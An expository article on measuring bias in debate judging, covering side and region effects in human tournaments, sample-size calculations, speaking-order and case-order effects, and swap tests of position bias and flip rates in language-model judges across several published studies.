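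It may also help explain why vetoes at Easters showed significant imbalance more often than results did. Of the 18 preliminary motions, seven had vetoes that were significantly imbalanced in Tabbycat's test at the 2 percent level or stricter, but none had results that were significant even at 5 percent. Some of the difference comes from sample size, because every debate produces two vetoes and only one verdict.

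Vetoes are forecasts by people with an interest in the outcome. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran experiments at debating competitions and found that debaters become more confident in a position once they have to argue it. If this affects both sides equally, it should not by itself make the vetoes lopsided. A more serious problem is that a team may veto a motion because it expects the judges to be unfair about it. Vetoes and verdicts would then agree because of judge bias.

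### Allowing for the quality of the teams

*Topic side bias* (Hanes, 2009) controls for skill by comparing each college debate team's win rate on the affirmative with the same team's win rate on the negative. A team's gap may have causes other than the topic, such as a weaker speaker in a key affirmative role or harder opponents on one side. These differences should largely even out over many teams, unless something pushes them all in one direction, such as teams habitually preparing their negative arguments more thoroughly.

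In *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, Henson and Dorasil (2014) used the results of other debates to account for team quality. They studied the Tournament of Champions, the main championship of American high school debate, from 2004 to 2009. They made what they call transitive predictions: if team A beat team B, and B beat C, then A should beat C. In a statistical model that accounted for these predictions, side and region affected a team's chances of winning, but sex did not.

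They suggest that these biases may explain why so many results went against the predictions. Hanes's more ordinary explanation is that good teams have bad rounds. He estimates that even the best possible ranking of teams would leave about 20 percent of debates as upsets. But these upsets would be equally common on either side, so they can explain the failed predictions but not the effect of side that Henson and Dorasil found.

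Because contestants rotated sides and the analysis allowed for their quality, differences between contestants are unlikely to explain the gap in win rates between sides. But the gap could still come from judge bias, a real advantage to one side, or both, so the phrase "judging bias" in the paper's title is stronger than the evidence on side supports.

A region effect is stronger evidence of biased judging, because where a team comes from has no bearing on who won the debate. Region can still correlate with team quality, though. Predictions from a handful of earlier results measure quality only roughly, so if one region's teams are better than predicted, some of that difference will show up as a region effect.

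A sharper test of judge bias is to compare how the same teams do with and without judges from their own country. In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien examined the composition of judging panels at the world universities championship and found that judges favour teams from their own nation. Side bias cannot be tested this way, because judges do not belong to the affirmative or the negative.

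The two studies measured different things about sex, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. Tartakovsky found a gap between men's and women's results, which could reflect experience, coaching or judging. He found no sign that women did better before female judges. Henson and Dorasil looked for a gap that remained after allowing for quality.

Comparing many topics is another way to narrow down the causes. Hennigan and Brouwer did this in *Creating an open-source novel dataset to analyze side bias in NFA-LD*, which UNLV, their university, describes as a record of college debates over twelve years. NFA-LD is the National Forensic Association's version of Lincoln–Douglas debate. The association's *Competition* page describes it as one-on-one policy debate with a single resolution each year. Hennigan and Brouwer tested for an overall side bias and for biases specific to certain topics.

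The rules and the pool of judges change slowly, while the resolution changes every year. If the negative's win rate jumped from 48 to 58 percent when the topic changed and fell back the year after, the format would be an unlikely cause. A steady 54 percent across twelve topics would point to something the topics have in common. That might be the format, the judges, or the wording, since policy resolutions usually ask the affirmative to defend a change.

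A topic-specific bias in win rates can come from judges' opinions about the topic as well as from the topic itself. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis at Texas Tech University, found signs of political bias in the results of parliamentary debates. If judges lean left, the affirmative will win more often on left-wing motions than on right-wing ones, even if every topic is evenly balanced.

### How many debates are enough

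Suppose one side's true win rate is 55 percent. How many debates would an auditor need to notice?

With a fair motion and *n* independent debates, the observed win rate varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. A test at the 5 percent level flags results more than 1.96 standard deviations away. To catch a real imbalance 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true rate has to lie about 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. The gap between the true rate and one half must therefore be about 2.8 × 0.5/√*n*, which gives

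*n* ≈ (1.4/gap)²

For a true win rate of 55 percent, the gap is 0.05 and the auditor needs about 780 debates. For 52 percent, the auditor needs about 4,900. A larger advantage is easier to detect, so at 60 percent the auditor needs only about 190.

A single motion is debated in far fewer rooms than that. With 15 rooms, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an imbalance only if one side's true win rate is at least about 85 percent. With 29 rooms, it would flag a motion with a true rate of 55 percent about one time in ten, hardly more often than a fair one. A motion labeled "probably balanced" may therefore still give one side an advantage that matters a good deal to the teams.

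By contrast, Hua's season of 13,310 debates, if they were independent, would be enough to detect a true win rate as small as 51.2 percent, an imbalance few debaters would care about. The research group's sample of 1,000 debates falls in between and is enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 54.4 percent.

Testing more motions makes a false alarm more likely. The 2025 World Schools championship had eight preliminary motions, with 28 or 29 results on each, and Tabbycat's test flagged one of them as unbalanced at the 5 percent level. This was the motion on whether the Holy See should recognise China's underground Catholic church, which the negative won 20 to 9. If all eight motions were fair and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the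 number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and the Holy See motion's *p*-value of 0.04 is well above it.

Splitting a log by motion can also hide an imbalance between the sides. In the fifth round at Parlance, the opposition won 22 of 25 debates across three motions about policing. Tabbycat marked all three "balance inconclusive", apparently because each had fewer than ten results. Over the five preliminary rounds, the opposition won 88 of 133 debates, or 66 percent. If the motions were fair and the debates independent, a split that uneven would occur about once in 5,000 tournaments. At the World Schools championship, by comparison, the affirmative won 120 preliminary debates and the negative won 110.

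Real verdicts are not independent, however, because the same teams and judges return. The 1,424 teams in Hua's season appeared about 19 times each. Repeated teams have a limited effect on an estimate of side advantage, because a strong team that switches sides adds wins to both, but a judge who favors one side does so in every debate.

Suppose 20 human judges each decide 50 debates, and their personal rates of voting negative vary around the average with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Chance alone gives the overall win rate across the 1,000 debates a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The choice of judges adds another 1.6 (7 divided by the square root of 20), and the two combine to about 2.2. The 1,000 debates are therefore about as informative as 500 independent ones. Including the variation among judges moves a result of 560 wins for the negative from 3.8 to 2.7 standard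 deviations from an even split, and raises its *p*-value from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 140.

Analysts account for correlated verdicts by clustering, which means treating a set of related verdicts, rather than each verdict, as the unit that varies. Tartakovsky clustered results by tournament round in one model and by debater in another. For the research group, whose 1,000 verdicts all come from one automated judge, the natural unit is the motion. The group would learn little about other motions by running more debates on the same few, so it would need to add new ones.

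## The advantage of speaking first or last

Suppose the negative always spoke last in the research group's 1,000 debates, and that speaking last was the only cause of its surplus of wins. The judge may have fairly rewarded arguments that the other side had no chance to answer, or it may have given extra weight to whatever it read last.

An auditor can swap the order of two separate answers, but printing the speeches of a debate in reverse order would not settle the matter, because the later speech replies to the earlier one. Suppose the affirmative argues that letting people vote at 16 raises turnout, and the negative replies that the turnout figures come from a country with compulsory voting. In reverse order, the negative attacks figures that nobody has mentioned, and the affirmative then presents them without answering the objection.

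### Sequential and simultaneous debates

The problem arises because the debate is *sequential*, so the second debater reads the first debater's speech before replying. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) explains that in a *simultaneous* debate, each debater sees only the speeches from earlier rounds. Over three rounds of sequential debate, the second debater can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first can answer only two. Over three rounds of simultaneous debate, each debater can answer only its opponent's first two speeches.

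The two speeches in a simultaneous round don't depend on each other, so an auditor can show the judge either one first. This removes the advantage the format gives to one speaker, but not the judge's preference for the first or second position, which the auditor can measure by swapping the speeches. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judge models often preferred one position, and that the preference was stronger in debates than in the other procedures. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found a similar preference in GPT-4-Turbo and in human judges.

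Running both formats gives a rough estimate of how much of a last-speaker advantage comes from the judge's slot preference and how much from the sequential format. Suppose every simultaneous debate is shown in both orders and the speech printed second wins 53 percent of the time, while the second speaker wins 60 percent of sequential debates. If the slot preference is equally strong in both formats, it accounts for about three points of the ten-point advantage, and the sequential format accounts for the other seven. Those seven points could also include some judge bias, if the judge gives an unanswered rebuttal more credit than it deserves.

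### Second debaters before a model judge

Carro and colleagues ran both formats in their 2025 experiment on 145 moral dilemmas and opinion questions. The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of the six pairs of debaters held two sequential debates on every question, with a different model opening each time, which gave 290 verdicts per pair.

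If the second debater had an even chance in every debate, its wins would follow a binomial distribution centred on 145, and it would win at least 163 debates, or 56 percent, only about 2 percent of the time. In five of the six pairs, the second debater's wins fell far into the upper tail of this distribution. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second debater still won more than half the debates. In that pair, o3 won 76 percent of the debates, and speaking order can change fewer results when one debater usually wins from either position.

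Carro and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias in the judge. But they also say the second debater gets an extra chance to attack and a final word that the opponent has no chance to refute, so even a faultless judge might not have split the wins evenly.

The judge's instructions were to decide both which debater made the more convincing case and which stance was right. The second debater may well have made the more convincing case. But speaking order has no bearing on whether a doctor should pay for a patient's operation, so a judge deciding which stance is right ought to allow for the first debater having had no chance to answer the last speech.

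A more basic problem is that speaking order was confounded with the stance each debater defended. The opening model chose its stance after reading a description of the judge's character, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own views. In one example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often dropped their own view to suit the character described, but the real judge never played that character and was instructed to be objective. First debaters therefore often defended a stance that they did not hold, and that the judge may not have held either.

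The judge does seem to have had firm opinions. Over the 12 sequential debates on a question, it chose the same stance 85.9 percent of the time on average, even though the debaters kept changing. Suppose that it picks its favourite stance 86 percent of the time regardless of order, and that the first debater has chosen the other stance in 60 percent of debates (an invented figure). The second debater then wins

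0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 57 percent

of the debates, or about 166 out of 290. That is a statistically significant result, from a judge that pays no attention to speaking order.

Debates in which the two models in a pair chose opposite stances avoid this problem. Each model defended the same stance in both debates and only the opener changed, so each stance came first once and second once. A surplus of wins for the second debater in these debates would have to come from order. When both models chose the same stance, that stance came first both times, so its merits can't be separated from the effect of speaking first. Analysing the two groups of questions separately would show how much of the result is due to order, though not how much of the order effect is due to the judge.

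The binomial distribution also assumes that the verdicts are independent, and these are not. When both models in a pair choose the same stance, a judge with a firm opinion gives the second debater either both wins or neither. In the worst case, the 290 verdicts carry only as much information as 145 independent ones, and the second debater needs about 169 wins for a significant result instead of 163. Results far beyond the threshold would remain significant after that correction. But all six pairs argued the same questions before the same judge, so the five significant results are not independent confirmations.

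The debate format also affected how the models ranked. Carro and colleagues rated them with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. In simultaneous debates, GPT-4o scored 53 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, enough to predict that it would win about 58 percent of debates between the two. In sequential debates, it scored 6 points below Gemini. Some of that difference may be chance, but a developer choosing between the two models could have picked a different one depending on the format.

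### Audience votes on debate.org

Last speakers also do well with human audiences. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* used written debates from debate.org, a website where users argued in rounds and readers voted for a winner. Excluding forfeits and close votes, the con side won 63.1 percent of three-round debates, 55.1 percent of four-round debates and 62.1 percent of five-round debates. The researchers thought con probably won more because it often spoke last.

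A rule that ignores the arguments and names whichever side spoke last matched the audience in 67.5 percent of 6,058 debates. LLaMA2-70B, a language model that read the debates it judged, matched the audience in 65.7 percent. An automated judge can therefore agree with human voters about two-thirds of the time without understanding the arguments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 82 and 86 percent, so they must have used more than the speaking order.

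The researchers tested for bias using 1,300 debates, chosen so that the last speaker had won exactly half according to the audience. GPT-3.5 named the last speaker the winner in 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 64 percent. They treat the excess as a bias towards the closing side and report the same tendency in GPT-4.

This inference assumes that the audience was right. Suppose instead that last speakers deserve to win 75 percent of debates, and that the audience picks the wrong winner 15 percent of the time, whichever speaker deserves to win. The table shows the results for 1,000 debates.

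| | Last speaker deserved to win | Last speaker deserved to lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience chose the last speaker | 637.5 | 37.5 | 675 |
| Audience chose the other side | 112.5 | 212.5 | 325 |

The last speaker wins 67.5 percent of the votes, as on debate.org. A balanced set takes half its debates from each row. A faultless judge would name the last speaker in 94 percent of the top-row debates and 35 percent of the bottom-row debates, or about 64.5 percent overall. GPT-3.5 named the last speaker at almost exactly that rate. The 75 and 15 percent figures are invented, but an audience error rate of 15 percent is plausible. When two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves, each disagreed with the audience more than 20 percent of the time. GPT-3.5's tendency to choose last speakers could be a bias, a fair response to a real advantage, or some of both.

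The evidence of judge bias is much stronger for features that cannot affect which side deserves to win. The prompt ended by listing the two sides as possible answers, and GPT-3.5 chose con more often when con was listed second. Changing the order of the list did not change the debate, so the judge's bias caused the shift. GPT-4 also favoured the side listed second.

The labels for the two sides also had a large effect. With con always listed second, GPT-3.5 named con the winner in 53 percent of the balanced set when the sides were called A and B, and in 76 percent when they were called 1 and −1. The wording of the question mattered as well. When GPT-3.5 was asked to name the loser instead of the winner, it matched the audience only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

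These versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from November 2023, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to current models.

### When the first speaker wins

Speaking last is not always an advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran an experiment at Brown University in which 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. In six alternating speeches, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers also gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon. The human judges picked the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second.

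The same figures give the first speaker's win rate. The first speaker won 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first, and 59 percent when it spoke second, since the first speaker then won whenever the judge was wrong. The two groups were nearly equal in size (179 and 190 people), so the overall win rate should be close to the average of the two rates, 61 percent. First speakers won 224 of the 369 debates, or 61 percent.

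An auditor could see first speakers' 61 percent win rate in the verdict log without knowing who committed any of the crimes. A fair coin would give a split that uneven about once in 20,000 tries. To show that the judges made mistakes, the auditor would also need to know that the true side spoke first in about half the debates. The true side spoke first in 179 debates, but first speakers won 224, so at least 45 verdicts were wrong. The judges were actually wrong in about 178 debates and right only 52 percent of the time. Most of their mistakes cancelled out in the win rate because some favored the first speaker and others favored the second.

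Speaking second gave little of its usual advantage in this experiment. Each model wrote its rebuttal against a fixed summary of the opposing claim, not the opponent's actual words, so the second speaker learned nothing from the first speech. The speeches would therefore probably have made sense in the other order too, but the researchers kept the order fixed within each story, and there were only four stories.

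Liu and colleagues state that their design balances speaking order so that it is not confounded with which side is right, but the balance holds only across the four stories. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. The table gives the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts and a rough measure of each story's difficulty. The difficulty measure comes from a mystery website where readers voted on the suspects after reading the original story, without seeing a debate. The last column is the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes cast against either the culprit or the innocent suspect used in the debate.

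| Story | True side spoke | Debate judges correct | Culprit's share of readers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 53% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 86% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 58% |

Two of the four stories put the true side first. Four stories form six possible pairs, so if order made no difference, that pair would be the two stories judges found easiest one time in six. The paper reports a *p*-value below 0.001 for the order effect, but that calculation treats the 369 judges as independent even though they all read versions of the same four cases.

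The readers' votes are some evidence that the order effect is real. Readers found one story easy and one hard in each group, yet the debate judges did much better on both stories in which the true side spoke first. This is suggestive at best, because a debate presents only selected evidence and may make an easy story hard. In the briefcase story, for example, both suspects are train porters, and much of the case depends on their manners.

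Six language models also judged the four debates that contained no rhetorical tricks. They chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while the human judges of those debates did so in 51 of 72. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish that the models favour second speakers. But the models and the people read the same four debates, so the stories cannot explain the gap. Anyone who replaces human judges with a model should measure the model's order effect separately, because the model may favour the opposite position.

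### The order of the cases

The order in which a judge takes its cases can also create patterns in its rulings. The best-known example comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. About 65 percent of rulings at the start of a session favoured the prisoner. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 percent after the break.

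A prisoner's place in the queue doesn't affect whether they deserve parole, so the pattern looks like judge bias. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire of making decisions and default to refusing, which is easier. But nobody had assigned the places at random. If weaker cases tended to come up just before breaks, judges who never tired would have produced a similar pattern.

Danziger and colleagues anticipated this objection. The order normally depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the proceedings. The judge chose when to take a break, but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. They also found no sign that cases were deliberately ordered by the seriousness of the crime, the time served or the number of earlier prison terms. These are good checks, but arrival order was still not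 randomized, and a case file does not record everything that makes a request strong or weak.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* summarises two objections that critics have raised. The first is that the judges may have ordered the cases by difficulty. The second is that timing alone can exaggerate the effect if approvals take longer than refusals. In the parole data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones took 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study had overestimated the effect.

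Timing could do this. Suppose a parole judge hears cases for 15 minutes before each break. Prisoners arrive in random order, and half of them deserve parole. An approval takes 10 minutes and a refusal takes 5. The judge can guess which the next case will be, and takes the break early if that case won't fit in the time left.

The first case in a session ends in approval half the time. The first two cases have four equally likely sequences: two approvals, an approval then a refusal, a refusal then an approval, and two refusals. Two approvals would take 20 minutes, which is too long for the session, so in that sequence the judge goes to lunch after the first case and postpones the second. Among the second cases the judge hears, one in three ends in approval. A third case fits only after two refusals, with five minutes left, so it is always a refusal. The approval rate falls from 50 percent to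 33 percent to zero, although the judge decides every case correctly.

The example works only if the judge can tell roughly how long the next case will take, which is less likely given the procedure Danziger and colleagues describe. Other parole hearings show a similar but weaker pattern, so the criticisms may explain much of the effect's size but not all of it.

Random ordering keeps the mix of cases from varying systematically with their position. In the bank studied in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, an electronic system handed out loan cases in sequence, and credit officers could not influence the order. The researchers also checked whether repayment rates varied with the time of day of the decision, since a difference would have suggested that the mix of cases changed.

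An experimenter can also set the order directly. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants ruled on two applications, the MS scenario and the depression scenario. They generally found the MS application acceptable when they read it first, but tended to refuse it after ruling on the depression application. Their verdicts on the depression application hardly changed with the order.

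Judging each debate in a fresh session prevents earlier debates from influencing an automated judge's later verdicts. Putting 20 debates into one prompt to save money would allow that influence. If the research group's file also listed the motions by topic, a run of wins for the negative side near the end of each prompt could come from either the motions or the judge. Shuffling the debates before each run would let the group tell these two causes apart.

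## Showing the same answers in reverse order

If two answers were written separately, the order in which they are shown does not affect which is better. An auditor can therefore test a judge by showing it the same pair in both orders. For example, the auditor could give the judge two answers, X and Y, to a question about removing a wine stain, with X first in one session and Y first in another.

If the judge picks X in both orders, its preference followed the answer. If it picks whichever answer came first, its two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. The auditor can tell this without knowing which answer is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to test judges without human labels.

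The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different winner when the answers swap slots. *Position bias* is a preference for one slot, measured as that slot's win rate minus one half when every pair appears in both orders. Each answer then appears once in each slot, so a judge that ignored the order would give each slot exactly half the wins, even if one model wrote all the better answers. The letters "A" and "B" usually stay with the slots, so a preference for a letter also counts as position bias.

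### How many verdicts must be wrong

Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that the judge has to choose. Let *f* be the share of pairs on which the first slot wins both times, and *s* the share on which the second slot wins both times. The flip rate is *f* + *s*. On all other pairs the same answer wins twice, so each slot wins once. The first slot's position bias is therefore

*f* + (1 − *f* − *s*)/2 − 1/2 = (*f* − *s*)/2

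A flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one. A pair that doesn't flip contains two right verdicts or two wrong ones. If *w* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the worse answer both times, the share of all verdicts that are wrong is

error = (*f* + *s*)/2 + *w*

Since *w* cannot be negative, the error rate is at least half the flip rate. Since *f* + *s* is never smaller than the gap between *f* and *s*, the flip rate is at least twice the size of the position bias. The error rate is therefore at least as large as the position bias.

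The research group can apply this to its written opening cases. The affirmative won 55 percent of the time when printed first and 47 percent when printed second, so the negative won 53 percent when printed first. The first slot's average win rate is therefore 54 percent, a position bias of four points. If one case in every pair was better, the judge flipped on at least 8 percent of the pairs and got at least 4 percent of its verdicts wrong. If the group has kept the two verdicts on each pair together, it can count the flips directly, which may well give a higher minimum error rate.

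The judge's error rate may be much higher than its position bias suggests, because preferences for opposite slots cancel in the average. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs in both orders, and picks the first slot both times on 200 pairs and the second slot both times on another 200. Its position bias is zero, but one of the two verdicts on each of those 400 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 percent of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong.

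Real judges come close to this. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested three models, which they do not name, by asking for 12 verdicts on each pair in each order. On one set of 839 pairs, a model leaned towards the first slot on 30.3 percent of the pairs and towards the last slot on 32.6 percent. It gave the same winner in all 24 runs on only 37.1 percent. (The other 62.9 percent is not a flip rate in the sense used here, because a single stray verdict in 24 was enough to disqualify a pair.)

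*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test built on answers that contain advertising, includes a similar case. Of eight judges, only GPT-5.4 had an estimated position preference that was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both of the study's conditions. But reversing the order of the answers changed its verdicts in 21 percent of cases in one condition and 28 percent in the other, averaged over the questions it had to answer.

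The test also misses every mistake the judge makes in both orders. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or always chose the worse one, would never flip. In the formula, *w* can be anything up to the share of pairs that don't flip, so a judge that never flips could have any error rate from zero to 100 percent.

The minimum holds only if each pair has one correct verdict. If two answers are equally good and the judge has to pick one, both choices are equally defensible, so a flip is not a mistake. Allowing the judge to declare a tie fixes this, because each pair then has one correct verdict, which may be "tie", and a judge that changes its verdict is wrong at least once.

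### Flips caused by chance

A verdict can flip without the slot having caused the change. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would flip on half of all pairs but favour neither slot, so the auditor could not call it biased. The minimum error would still apply, since a wrong verdict is wrong whatever produced it.

To separate random error from the effect of answer order, the auditor has to run the judge several times in each order. Suppose it picks X in 90 percent of runs when X is first and 60 percent when X is second. One run in each order will give different winners 42 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Two runs with X first will differ 18 percent of the time, and two runs with X second 48 percent, which averages 33 percent. Random error therefore accounts for 33 of the 42 points, and answer order for the other nine.

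Those nine points are the square of the 30-point shift in the judge's preference (0.3² = 0.09). In general, if the judge picks X with probability *q*₁ in one order and *q*₂ in the other,

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within an order = (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

The right-hand side is zero only when the order makes no difference. Because it is a square, a shift towards the first slot on one pair cannot cancel a shift towards the second slot on another.

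In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a simpler measure of random error called *repetition stability*, the share of identical runs that return the judge's most common verdict, averaged over all prompts. They gave 15 judges a sample of prompts three times each, at temperature one. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, GPT-4o's verdict changed on 24 percent of pairs when the answers were shown in reverse order. Its repetition stability was 1.00 after rounding, so chance can explain very few of those changes.

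Other judges are far less consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, gave the same verdict in three identical runs on only 61.3 percent of MT-Bench cases. A single swap would make such a judge look sensitive to order even if order had no effect on its verdicts.

Some published figures mix run-to-run noise with position bias. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs 50 times each, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate and interprets it as run-to-run noise. But the order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the 13.6 percent may be due to position bias.

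The two causes also interact. Vardasbi and colleagues found that, for at least 93 percent of pairs in each of their tests, the judge gave the same verdict in all 12 runs of at least one of the two orders. They suggest that a verdict is stable when the judge's preferred answer is also in its preferred position, and varies between runs when the two preferences conflict.

### Twenty-one judges on the same pairs

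Norman and colleagues ran the largest swap test so far in their study of 21 judges. They measured position bias on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, set the temperature to zero, and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. The reported bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models tended to have less bias, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, which had a bias of 0.083.

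Seventeen of the judges also judged the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-consistency score, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement with itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash was next at 0.988, but its reported position bias of 0.125 was the second largest of all. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox, though it isn't surprising, since a judge that always chose the answer shown first would agree with itself perfectly. Anyone who checked only self-consistency would have rated these two judges the most reliable.

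A position bias of 0.192 would mean, by the argument above, that Qwen 3 8B got at least 19 percent of its verdicts wrong. It would also require a flip rate of at least 38 percent, but Norman and colleagues report 18.9 percent for the same judge on the same benchmark. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures have a flip rate below the required minimum of twice the bias.

Ties are the likely reason. Judges could call an MT-Bench pair a tie, but the study's formula subtracts one half from the share of verdicts for the first slot. Suppose a judge with no slot preference declares a tie 20 percent of the time. It picks each slot in 40 percent of its verdicts, so the formula gives it a bias of 0.10. If ties counted as half a win for each slot, its bias would be zero, and the rule about flips would hold again.

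So the safe minimum for the error rate is half the flip rate, not 0.192, because a changed verdict is wrong at least once even when ties are allowed. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, that minimum is about 9.5 percent. The ranking of judges by position bias is also doubtful, since a judge could change its rank by declaring more or fewer ties.

Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench in 2023, showed three judges pairs of similar answers in both orders, and only GPT-4 kept its verdict more than 60 percent of the time. In the 2026 study, the median judge changed about 9 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench. The two figures come from different pairs of answers, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement.

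Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 answer pairs in mathematics, coding and other subjects where one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate there was 17 percent. Because the right verdicts are known, JudgeBench shows how far a judge's actual error rate exceeds the minimum implied by its flips.

| Judge | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Minimum error implied | Measured error |
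|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 12.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% |

Every judge in the table made far more mistakes than its flips could prove, though the comparison is approximate because the measured errors come from a separate run with one verdict per pair. GPT-5.4 flipped less often than MiniMax M2.7 but was wrong more often. An auditor without an answer key who chose the judge with fewer flips would have picked the less accurate one.

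### Which pairs flip

Shi and colleagues found that judges flipped most when two answers were close in quality, as might be expected. They had the judges compare answers from 30 models with answers from one fixed baseline model, and measured the quality gap by how far each model's win rate was from one half. Flips were most common for models that won about half the time, and rare for models that nearly always won or nearly always lost. Prompt length made very little difference.

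Part of that pattern follows from how the win rates were calculated. Shi and colleagues took them from the judges' own verdicts and counted a flipped pair as half a win for each side. A model whose pairs all flipped would therefore have a win rate of exactly one half and a measured quality gap of zero, however good its answers were. But a model could also reach one half by winning half its pairs in both orders and losing the rest in both, so the calculation alone doesn't make flips common near one half. The higher flip rates on JudgeBench, where the answers are harder to tell apart, are independent evidence of a link between flips and small quality gaps.

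Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all cut to about the same length. When the judges had to choose a winner, they flipped on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. The researchers suspect that judges choose by position when they cannot see a difference in quality. But the summaries in flipped pairs were barely more alike than those in other pairs, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This does not rule out the explanation, because similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality.

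Which slot benefited depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article printed before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52 percent of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1 percent. With the article printed after them, the figures were 7 and 26 percent. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. An auditor who measures a judge's position bias with one prompt therefore can't assume that the bias will even have the same direction with another.

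Allowing judges to answer "Equal" increased the share of pairs with a changed verdict in six of the eight combinations, because judges now also moved between "Equal" and a preference. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 27 to 39 percent, although outright reversals fell to 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its share rose from 53 to 70 percent.

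Verdicts changed least when judges could answer "Equal" and also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on specific criteria. Under these conditions, they answered "Equal" in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9 to 29 percent. Because a judge can give consistent verdicts by answering "Equal" both times, an auditor should report how often it picked the same winner as well as how often its verdict changed.

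### Upgraded and newer judges

Replacing a judge with a better model usually reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the flip rate was 32 percent for the smallest Qwen3 and between 11.7 and 14.7 percent for the MiniMax releases. The latest release, M2.7, had the 14.7 percent rate, so at least 7 percent of its verdicts were wrong.

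Among the eight judges, those with fewer flips tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.957). This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the eight models come from only two families and were tested on one set of questions. The pattern does not hold for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 on JudgeBench.

The smallest Qwen3's results also show that verdicts can often be wrong even when they don't flip. It was right on only 46.3 percent of the LLMBar pairs. If its accuracy was the same when averaged over both orders, flips account for 16 points of its 53.7 percent error rate. The other 38 points come from pairs on which it chose the worse answer both times. It chose the better answer both times on only about 30 percent of pairs.

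Some of the models released since Norman and colleagues finished their study have also taken a swap test with known answers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw added. The edit typically changed 2 percent of the text. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. The researchers recorded how often the judges were right in each order and how often they were right in both.

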